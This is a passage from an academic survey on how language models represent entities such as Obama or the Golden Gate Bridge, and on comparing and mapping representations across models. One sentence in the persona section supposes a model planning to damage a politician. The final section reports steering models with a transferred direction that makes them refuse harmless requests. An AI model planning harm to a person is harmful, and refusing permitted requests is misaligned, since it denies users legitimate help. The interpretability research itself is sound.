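Fodor's theory had difficulty explaining why a text-only model's state for the Golden Gate Bridge is about the bridge and not about texts. Other causal theories face the same problem. Rhee describes the causal chain as running from the world to human practice, then to language, training data and the model's parameters. Both the bridge and the texts are in that chain, so being in it doesn't determine which of them the state is about.

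Out-of-date answers don't settle the question. If workers painted the bridge blue tonight, the model would still describe it as orange. So would a person who hadn't heard the news, and that person's belief would still be about the bridge.

A better test would use a case where the facts about a bridge differ from what is usually written about it. Researchers could tell the model that most guidebooks give the wrong opening date for a bridge and that city records give the right one, then ask how old the bridge is and what a typical guidebook would say its age is. If changing one of the model's internal states altered the first answer but not the second, that would be evidence that the state is about the bridge rather than what guidebooks say about it.

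More varied data would also help, because a state that responds to photographs and to texts in many languages is harder to explain as a state about texts. But a small model trained only to continue text may never need to distinguish a thing from the texts about it. If both interpretations predicted the same effects for the model's states, no intervention could decide between them. The model's training history might decide, if a state's function determines what it refers to. Otherwise there would be no fact about whether a state represents the thing or the texts.

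### The person or the public persona

From 2005 to 2014, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative television pundit who was also called Stephen Colbert. A model's state for that name could represent the comedian, the character or both. An intervention could help determine which, because the two have different properties. If researchers can change the character's political opinions in the model without changing the comedian's, the model has at least partly separate representations of the comedian and the character.

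It is harder to say whether a model represents a politician or her public persona when the training data describes her only through speeches and official photographs, because everything true of the persona seems true of the person too. Retraining the model on her diaries might separate the two, but would only show what the retrained model represents. Researchers can learn more about the original model by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "In private, she disagreed with her own speeches." If the model infers that she was insincere, it is treating the speeches as the acts of a person who also has a private life. If neither test separates the two, there may be no fact about which one the model represents. This would matter little for most factual questions, but it could matter if a model planned to damage "her" and an overseer needed to know whether she or only her reputation was in danger.

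### One entity or two

The state a model forms from the name "John Smith" alone is the clearest case where there may be no single referent. By intervening on that state, researchers might find that it has two separable parts, one that gives access to facts about the architect and one that does so for the surgeon. Each part could then have its own referent, and the researchers would have missed a distinction that already existed.

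If the parts can't be separated, training on more text about the two men might teach the model to tell them apart. But this would create two new states rather than show what the old one referred to. Only the old state's history could still give a reason to say it referred to one man rather than the other, based on either the amount of text about him or the answers that people rewarded.

If the history doesn't favour either man, we can apply Lewis's view that a term with two equally good candidates refers equally to both. It is then natural to call one of the model's statements true if it is true of both men and false if it is false of both. "John Smith is a man" is true, and "John Smith was born in Paris" is false. "John Smith was born in York" is neither, because it is true of the surgeon and false of the architect. This is more informative than saying the state refers to nobody, because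 it explains why some of the model's statements are correct.

### Names without a bearer

A name can also fail to refer because there are no candidates. In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet, later called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it did not exist. The name had no referent even while astronomers thought it did, so people can also be unaware that a name refers to nothing. Evidence about the solar system settled the question, which no experiment on astronomers' brains could have done. Likewise, finding out whether a model's state for a newly proposed planet refers to anything would take astronomical evidence, not experiments on the model.

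Sherlock Holmes is different, because everyone agrees that there was no such detective. Some philosophers think the name refers to nothing, while others think it refers to a fictional character, an abstract thing that Arthur Conan Doyle created. Experiments can show whether a model stores Holmes's address as a fact about London or as part of a story, but they can't show which philosophers are right, because the two sides can agree on everything about the model and still disagree about whether fictional characters exist.

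### Reference as a profile

These cases are hard partly because we expect one internal state to connect to one thing. Rhee argues that this is wrong even for people. We can't inspect what someone else associates with "Paris", so we judge whether they mean the city by what they do with the word, including whether they can answer questions about it and accept corrections. One person may think of the Louvre and another of a childhood holiday, and they can still talk about the same city. For Rhee, a referential profile consists of many such abilities that converge on one thing.

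Rhee also explains how training could build profiles in a model. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score z, which softmax turns into a probability p. The effect of each score on the error L is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the correct token, and p for every other token

Suppose the context is "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1. The values are −0.4 and 0.1, so training raises the score for "France" and lowers the score for "Texas". In a context about Paris in Texas, it would do the reverse. Each example therefore lowers the scores of wrong continuations as well as raising the score of the right one, which could be how one name comes to have several profiles that depend on context.

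Rhee thinks the Golden Gate Bridge feature is evidence for such a profile, because it responds to the whole name even though the model receives the name as several tokens. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language, without perceiving or understanding things as people do.

Clusters, interventions and answers to questions each measure part of a profile, so a profile describes the evidence better than a single link does. It also lets a researcher describe the bare-name state in detail without deciding which John Smith it refers to. But the shift from Ada to Ben preserves every description and inference in a profile, so determining what its parts jointly refer to also requires the causal chain from the world.

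### States that nobody can interpret

Researchers can identify an internal state precisely without knowing what it represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes designation from interpretation. Designating a state means specifying which one is under study, for example by its coordinates or by a procedure that reliably finds it. Interpreting it means explaining what it represents in human concepts. For example, "neuron 10,941 in layer 2" designates a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, and calling it "the Obama cell" interprets it.

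Pierucci and colleagues suggest that some states may have no adequate human interpretation. They call these xeno-representations. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly describes what these have in common, but the model might be using a more exact similarity for which people have no concept.

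They support the possibility with a counting argument. If a network had infinitely many possible states, there would be more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions would have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and so has 2ᴺ possible divisions. Each can be described in principle, though the description may be far too long to use.

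This shows only that describable divisions are a small share of the possible ones. Most divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what a network does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and leave open whether trained models use any xeno-representations. They also point out that researchers usually start from a human concept and look for a matching state, so the failure to find xeno-representations is weak evidence that none exist.

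One proposal for finding a representation with no ordinary interpretation is to start from the model. A candidate should recur across different prompts, and changing it should have specific, repeatable effects that random changes of the same size don't have. Attempts to label it should give weak or inconsistent results even though its effects stay the same. A candidate that meets these criteria could still have an ordinary interpretation that nobody has thought of.

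A genuine xeno-representation could still track one definite pattern in the world that people have no concept for, just as there were definite facts about magnetism before anyone had a concept of it. By contrast, researchers can identify the bare-name state exactly and describe both men in plain English, yet there may be no fact about which man the state refers to.

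## How alike are the representations of different models?

Knowing where one model represents Obama doesn't tell a researcher where another model does. Even two Qwen models have their Obama cells in different places. Researchers also can't match representations by comparing residual-stream vectors number by number, even if two models do exactly the same thing.

### Why raw coordinates don't match

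Suppose a model represents Alice as (1, 2), and a later layer takes the dot product of this vector with the weights (3, 1), giving 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Rotating both vectors by a quarter turn changes Alice to (−2, 1) and the weights to (−1, 3), but the result is still 2 + 3 = 5. If someone rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every weight that reads from it or writes to it, the model's outputs would stay the same, although nearly every number inside it would change. Two training runs therefore have little reason to arrive at the same coordinates.

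Rotating a model's states preserves the distances and angles between them. If the state for Obama was closer to the state for Merkel than to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, it still is after the rotation. Researchers therefore give two models the same inputs and compare how the resulting states are arranged in each model.

### Two measures of likeness

The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which the survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, defines as follows. Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs, containing the first model's state for that input, and let Y be the same for the second model. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ hold the dot product of every pair of inputs. Multiplying each on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ removes the effect of the average state and gives K̃ and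 L̃. Then

CKA(X, Y) = tr(K̃L̃) / √(tr(K̃K̃) · tr(L̃L̃))

Here tr(K̃L̃) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either model's space or scaling it evenly doesn't change it. The models can have different numbers of dimensions.

If each state is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation. Suppose model A, after centring, has Obama at −2, Merkel at −1 and the Golden Gate Bridge at 3. Model B has them at −1, −2 and 3, so its CKA with A is 13²/(14 × 14) ≈ 0.86. Model C has Obama and the bridge both at −1 and Merkel at 2, so its CKA with A is 3²/(14 × 6) ≈ 0.11.

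The other main measure is mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each input i, one finds the k inputs whose states are closest to it in each model, N(i) in the first and N′(i) in the second, and averages the overlap:

S = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If Obama's three nearest neighbours are Biden, Clinton and Merkel in one model and Biden, Clinton and Oprah Winfrey in the other, Obama's overlap is 2/3. This measure depends only on which neighbours are nearest, not on how far away they are. Stretching large distances more than small ones can therefore lower CKA without changing the overlap.

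### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's image of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same bridge, and a network that gets good enough at predicting photographs or sentences may end up modelling the things they show or describe.

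Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the overlap was small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 for one vision model and one language model, which is between one and two shared neighbours out of ten on average.

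### When predictions fix a representation

A more exact argument for likeness starts from what a model predicts. At its last step, a language model has a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each possible next token, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that f is fixed up to a linear map under two assumptions:

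1. Both models give every token the same probability after every text.
2. The vectors f(x) and the vectors g(y) each vary along every dimension of the space. This is the diversity condition.

The proof compares each token with a reference token y₀, which removes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side is the same for both models. If we write the equation for as many tokens as there are dimensions, we get Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) in each model. Diversity lets us choose tokens for which L is invertible, so f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every text.

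The diversity assumption is easy to satisfy, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The first assumption is harder, because separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee that a linear map connects two models' representations. The paper constructs two models that both cluster texts by their likely next token but arrange the clusters differently. For example, texts that lead to "Paris" might be next to those that lead to "Lyon" in one model and next to those that lead to "seven" in the other. If both models are almost certain of "Paris", this difference hardly affects their predictions. Making the models more confident can bring their predictions arbitrarily close, but no linear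 map connects the two arrangements.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice when they trained image classifiers that performed about equally well but had quite different representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which loosely fits the Platonic hypothesis.

The theorem also covers only the last state before the output, as does *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a later paper on approximate agreement. Models often separate entities much earlier. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the result to earlier layers and shows that their states are nearly fixed up to a rigid transformation such as a rotation. The accuracy of this approximation depends on whether later layers keep differences between states roughly in proportion, and they could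 easily fail to do so for facts about an entity. If later layers discard Obama's birthplace because the next word doesn't depend on it, the model's predictions do little to constrain how the earlier state stores it.

Even an exact linear relation between two representations doesn't guarantee a high CKA, because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved that two runs of a simple linear autoencoder from different random starting points almost surely have a CKA below 1. More data doesn't reliably bring the CKA closer to 1 on its own, but with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the CKA approaches 1 as the data grow.

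### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions with very different internal structures. They ask when one agent can be sure of translating its inner variables into another's. These are latent variables, which an agent infers instead of observing, such as the temperature of a gas. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, meet two conditions:

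1. They agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂.
2. Each agent's latent variable explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. Once the agent knows its value, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This is mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy. Redundancy means that one can work out the variable's value from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

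If either observation reveals Alice's variable, that information is common to both. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so it includes that information. This redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable would have to be computable from either one.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which came up more often.

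To apply this to entities, let X₁ and X₂ be two newspaper articles about the same John Smith. His identity could be a natural latent if each article makes clear which John Smith it is about and the articles have nothing else in common. An article that gives only his name fails the first requirement. Two articles based on the same press release fail the second, because they also share its wording.

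This theorem gives the most precise reason for expecting likeness, but it applies to ideal reasoners who already agree on their predictions. It doesn't show whether trained networks contain natural latents. It implies that Bob's variable contains the information needed for a translation, but not that the translation would be simple.

### How much likeness is chance?

Unrelated models score above zero on these measures, on average, because some of their neighbours match by chance. If the second model's k neighbours of an input were drawn at random from the other n − 1 inputs, each of the first model's k neighbours would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

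*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that chance affects CKA much more. The CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more alike even if they are unrelated. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, either effect could look like convergence.

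Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, recompute the scores for all the layers, take the highest, and repeat this many times. The threshold c is roughly the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, so it is somewhat above the average for chance. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c

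A score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10 gives a calibrated score of (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22. Suppose a wider pair of models scores 0.40 but has a threshold of 0.25. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20, so the wider pair is slightly less alike than the first, despite its higher raw score.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same number of Wikipedia pictures as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

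### Neighbours or distances?

However, CKA and mutual nearest neighbours differ in two ways. CKA compares representations across the whole set of inputs, while mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure. CKA also depends on the sizes of distances, which mutual nearest neighbours ignores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that only the second difference matters.

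To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared link has weight exp(−|log d − log d′|/τ), where d and d′ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ penalizes differences in length more. The table gives this weight for a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of each calibrated score remained on average.

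| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any score must fall as the standard gets stricter. The more informative results are that the local and global scores fell together and that the increase in both scores with model capability flattened.

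The tree may be less global than it looks. Shi and colleagues replied in October that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The trees also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

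They also question whether the global trend in CKA disappeared. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. When researchers calibrate the maximum CKA over layers, the layer with the highest chance level can dominate the threshold. In the LLaMA-1 family, this turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend with language-model size kept its original direction. So it is still unclear whether models converge globally.

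There is a good theoretical reason to expect different models to agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues analysed two training objectives that reward a model for placing related inputs together. In an idealised setting, where the first objective leads to a squared distance D, the second leads to 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is unchanged, but the second is no longer twice the first. Two models could therefore learn the same relations between inputs and still have a CKA below 1.

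### Pictures and text in finer detail

Shared neighbours can also be easy to find when there are few alternatives. Among 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of pictures, the closest match for a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while for a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can have different neighbours even though both are reasonable.

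Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when they searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024. Pairs of models that take the same kind of input kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. The score between the vision and language models also stayed stable if the number of neighbours was always 1% of the set.

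Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger set, which explains at least part of the fall. That smaller region also makes the result relevant to entities, because telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the 25 de Abril Bridge requires finer distinctions than placing bridges near bridges. A vision model and a language model seem to agree much less on these distinctions than two vision models do. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text isn't the whole explanation.

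Stronger language models also don't seem to be closing the gap with vision models. Koepke and colleagues extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, similarity to the vision model levelled off for recent language models, though the upward trend partly continued on some older benchmarks.

### Models that learned different languages

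Translations are a fairer test than captions, because a sentence and its translation contain nearly the same information. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that each learned a single language. The models had separate vocabularies and training texts, and English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text.

Across all 36 pairs of nine languages, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentence pairs. They didn't use Gröger's calibration, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. English and German scored 0.82, and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of a low score. Scores also increased with the amount of training text. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71,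 against 0.18 for shuffled pairs, so the similarity wasn't limited to one model design.

When Zhou and colleagues compared individual words instead of sentences, the averages were 0.36 for matching words and 0.03 for shuffled ones. Comparing words is more relevant to entities than comparing sentences, but most of the words aren't names. The models are similar enough that a rotation fitted on translated sentences can map states from one model to another.

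### Concepts within and across model families

A high CKA can hide differences in how models group things. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, therefore clustered each model's states and compared the clusters. For tokens i and j, let s(i, j) be 1 if a model assigns them to clusters in the same way, and lower the more their assignments differ. With s′ for the second model, the alignment score is

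1 − average of |s(i, j) − s′(i, j)| over all pairs of tokens

If one model puts "Obama" and "Merkel" in the same cluster and the other puts them in entirely separate clusters, that pair counts as a full disagreement.

Specht and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters matched each other well, especially at similar relative depths. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B matched much less well, although their middle layers still corresponded to some extent. This was the only pair from different families they compared, so it is weak evidence about families in general. Models in one family presumably also share more of their training data and methods, and we can't tell from this study which of these makes them alike.

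Specht and colleagues also measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations activate the same clusters within one model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was higher than for shuffled pairs by 0.049 in Qwen3 4B, 0.024 in Llama and 0.001 in GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English. They see this as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis. Their findings could be compatible with the results for single-language models, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure different things. If a model arranged English and Mandarin sentences in the same pattern but in separate regions of its space, CKA between the two sets would be high, but few clusters would contain both.

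### What an average leaves out

A mutual nearest-neighbour score is an average over inputs, so it doesn't show how many neighbours a particular input, such as Obama, shares across two models. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, a score of 0.30 could mean that every input shares three of its ten neighbours, or that 300 inputs share all ten and the other 700 share none. If Obama's overlap fell from ten neighbours to none, the score would drop by only 0.001.

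CKA is no better for this purpose. In one of Koepke and colleagues' tests, three directions accounted for 80% of its weight, so it probably reflects broad divisions more than individuals. The clustering method needs at least 50 of the 100,000 sampled tokens to form a cluster, and few people or places appear that often in 5,000 sentences. It also left more than half of the tokens, on average, outside any cluster.

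Researchers could instead report how much each entity's nearest neighbours overlap between two models. For 1,000 entities, they could average each model's states over many mentions of each entity, giving one point per entity, and then compare, say, Obama's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. By chance, the two lists would share at least one name about 10% of the time, and three or more names less than 0.01% of the time. Three shared names would therefore be good evidence that the models give Obama similar neighbours. A low overlap would be harder to interpret, because one model might put Obama among presidents and the other among Chicago politicians, and both could still answer the same questions about him correctly.

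## How can one model's representation of an entity be found in another?

Suppose researchers have found the state that represents Obama in model A and want to find the corresponding state in model B. They could repeat all their experiments on B, or they could use a cross-model map, a function that takes a state of A and returns the corresponding state of B. Methods for building such a map differ mainly in how much researchers must already know about which states correspond.

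### Fitting a map to known pairs

The simplest method uses anchor pairs, which are pairs of states, one from each model, that researchers can already match. Suppose model A represents Merkel as (1, 0) and the Golden Gate Bridge as (0, 1), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Only one linear map fits both pairs, a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). If Obama is at (0.6, 0.8) in A, his predicted position in B is (−0.8, 0.6). Researchers can then check whether B's state for Obama is the one closest to that point.

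Two pairs of anchor states are enough to determine a linear map in two dimensions. But if the states in both models have 2,048 dimensions, the map has about 4.2 million numbers, and a few hundred pairs can't determine them all. Researchers can use more pairs, penalise large numbers in the map (ridge regression), or allow only rotations and reflections. The last option, orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution. If the rows of X and Y are the anchor states in A and B, and XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best map multiplies a state of A by UVᵀ. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so this map works well only if distances between states are nearly the same in both models.

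Another approach describes each state by its similarity to the anchors instead of using a map. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares these anchors to landmarks. In the example, Obama's state has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with Merkel's and 0.8 with the bridge's in both models, although its coordinates differ between them.

Researchers can test a map more thoroughly with model stitching, in which they run the lower layers of A, map the result, and let the upper layers of B finish the prediction. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to pairs of models from the same family. GPT-2 small stitched to GPT-2 medium had a prediction error of 3.08, about the same as GPT-2 small alone (3.07) but worse than GPT-2 medium alone (2.77). The larger model could evidently use the mapped states, but it couldn't make up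 for what the smaller one had failed to compute. Stitching worked less well for Gemma 2, where joining the 2B model to the 9B model gave an error of 3.28, worse than either model alone.

### One dictionary for several models

If several models shared a list of features, the same entry could stand for the Golden Gate Bridge in all of them. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with such a list on four language models of about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the features are numbered the same way in all four. For each stretch of text, every encoder scores all the features. The method rescales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them across models, and activates the features with the highest totals in all four. Half the time, it uses only one randomly chosen model's scores to select the features, so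 that the autoencoder also works when only one model is available.

When one model selected the features, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' states, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. But its features' activity was 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as when researchers trained separate autoencoders and matched their features afterwards.

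Training partly causes this agreement, because each model's features have to reconstruct the other models' states as well as its own. The fairest comparison therefore has each model select its features separately. SPARC, an earlier method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE when the models selected features together, but lower ones when they selected them separately.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that earlier shared dictionaries match features across models only by index, while each model keeps its own direction for every feature. Their method, which they tested on vision models, has one common set of directions and a private set for each model. The common set explained about 54% of the variance, and adding the private sets raised this to 60%. Private features could be useful for entities, since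 one model may represent people that another doesn't.

A shared dictionary can locate an entity directly only if the entity has its own feature. It would presumably lack features for many rare entities, as the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did.

### One adapter pair per model

Connecting five models directly takes 20 separate maps, one for each direction between each pair. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, August 2026) instead connects each model to a common space, with one adapter that carries the model's states into the space and another that carries them out. Translating a state from model A to model B uses A's adapter into the space and B's adapter out of it. The adapters are trained to recover the original states, to translate between models, and to place different models' states for the same text close together. A new model can be added later by training only its own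 adapters, and 10,000 matched positions in text were enough for nearly the best results.

The researchers took one model's state for a text and searched 3,600 states from another model for the one that matched the same text. The closest state was the right one at least 99.6% of the time. In a second set of 3,600 texts, many of which were similar to each other, the closest state was right only 61% to 79% of the time, though the right one was usually among the ten closest.

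They also screened the models in advance, keeping a candidate only if a simple linear map to a Llama model found the right text more than half the time. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. The high retrieval scores therefore apply to models that a linear map could already match, and it evidently fails for some others.

### Matching without any pairs

A method called vec2vec needs no anchor pairs at all. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, applied it to embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. They trained each translator on a million texts from one model and a million different texts from the other. Four constraints take the place of pairs:

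- **Realistic output.** A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make this impossible.
- **Reconstruction.** Passing a vector through the common space and back to its own model should return the same vector.
- **Cycle consistency.** Translating a vector to the other model and back should also return it.
- **Preserved relations.** Translation should leave the similarities between vectors unchanged.

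For each translated vector, the researchers looked for the closest of 8,192 vectors in the target model. The closest vector came from the same text 99% of the time when they translated from Granite to GTR, and 95% from Granite to GTE. The results for some other pairs are less impressive than they look; for example, vectors from GTE and Stella already matched perfectly without translation.

The method did much worse on patient records. When translating from Granite to GTE, it matched only 8% of them correctly, although the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the right one was 0.85. The translator put each record in roughly the right area, but there were many similar records there. Medical text was also unlike the training data, which may have contributed, although tweets were unlike it too and the same translator matched 95% of those.

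Dar's mini-vec2vec gets similar or better results with a linear map and 60,000 texts instead of two million. It first groups each model's vectors into clusters and looks for the pairing π of clusters that maximises

Σ Sᵢⱼ S′π(i)π(j)

Here S and S′ are the similarities between clusters in the two models. The method then uses the matched clusters as anchors to pair each vector with an average of several likely counterparts. It fits a rotation to these pairs, then repeatedly improves both the pairs and the rotation.

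The same formula shows why similar entities are difficult to match without anchor pairs. Suppose that in both models Obama and Merkel have a similarity of 0.8, Obama and the bridge 0.2, and Merkel and the bridge 0.1. Counting each pair once, the correct matching scores 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.69. Swapping Obama and Merkel scores 0.8² + 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.68, so a little noise could give the wrong matching the higher score. If both politicians were equally similar to the bridge, the scores would be equal, and more computation would not help distinguish the two matchings. Adding landmarks would help only if Obama and Merkel differed in their similarity to them.

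### Five models with different architectures

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (October 2026) is a useful test of how well rotations can align different models' representations. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues compared four transformers and Mamba, which has no attention and compresses earlier text into a state of fixed size. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts and averaged each model's states over all the tokens in a text. They then rotated the five sets of states towards their common average, recomputed the average, and repeated these two steps until the average stopped changing.

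The researchers tested the rotations on 32 texts they had not used to fit them. At the final layer, after rotation, a text's state in one model was closest to the same text's state in another 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. Separate linear maps for each pair of models scored 82% to 85%. In the middle layers, the linear maps did better than the rotations, scoring 56% to 67% compared with 26% to 40%.

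The failure in the middle layers matters because models often distinguish entities long before the final layer. But the failure may come more from the method than from the models, since the researchers fitted each rotation on only about 128 texts. Kim and colleagues matched texts almost perfectly halfway through their models, using over a million matched positions after screening the models for compatibility.

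The rotations also worked poorly on mathematical notation. When they were used to pick the right text from ten of the same kind, the success rate was 90% for commands and lists but only 30% for mathematical expressions. It was 81% for ordinary prose full of numbers, so the difficulty was apparently with symbols rather than numbers.

The evidence that the models agree on which categories of text are similar was marginal after the researchers excluded code and foreign-language text. Every model places these far from everything else, which had inflated the correlation between models to 0.91. Without them, the correlation was 0.81, and shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average.

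In the other case, the type of question could explain the apparent link between a question's position in the common space and whether the model Pythia answered it correctly. Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of 24 factual questions right. Among factual questions alone, the researchers found no significant effect. A study of entities could easily make the same mistake by concluding that a map had found the representation of Obama when it had only distinguished politicians from bridges.

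### Does a mapped state have the same effects?

Even a correct match doesn't show that B uses the matched state. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that 14 models encoded information about whether an answer is correct in similar ways, but removing that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their predictions on average. A stronger test is to transfer a state or steering direction from A to B and check whether it has the same effects as B's own.

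In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) mapped directions from one model (A) into another (B) for 110 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of these directions makes a model refuse requests. If B's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 50%, and the one mapped from A raises them to 27%, the recovery is 54%. Recovery averaged 54% when they fitted the maps on ordinary questions, and 102% after they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, without labels, to the fitting data. Random directions recovered about 1%.

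The explanation is that a map can carry only what varied in the data used to fit it. Write the direction as δ, and let S keep the parts along which the data vary. The coverage score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

If the anchor states differ only in their first coordinate, and δ is (0.6, 0.8), then δS is (0.6, 0) and c is 0.6. The anchors provide no information about how to map the second coordinate. Across more than 16,000 runs, c tracked how well the transfer worked.

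What a map covers depends on exactly which states are in its fitting data. The ordinary questions used for fitting included 600 from a science test called ARC, but the maps recovered only 16% of the benefit of a direction for picking correct answers on that test. The direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, and the fitting data contained only questions. For entities, a map fitted on general text might cover the difference between politicians and bridges but not between Obama and Biden. The fitting data might also have to include states at the last token of a name, where researchers usually look for the entity.

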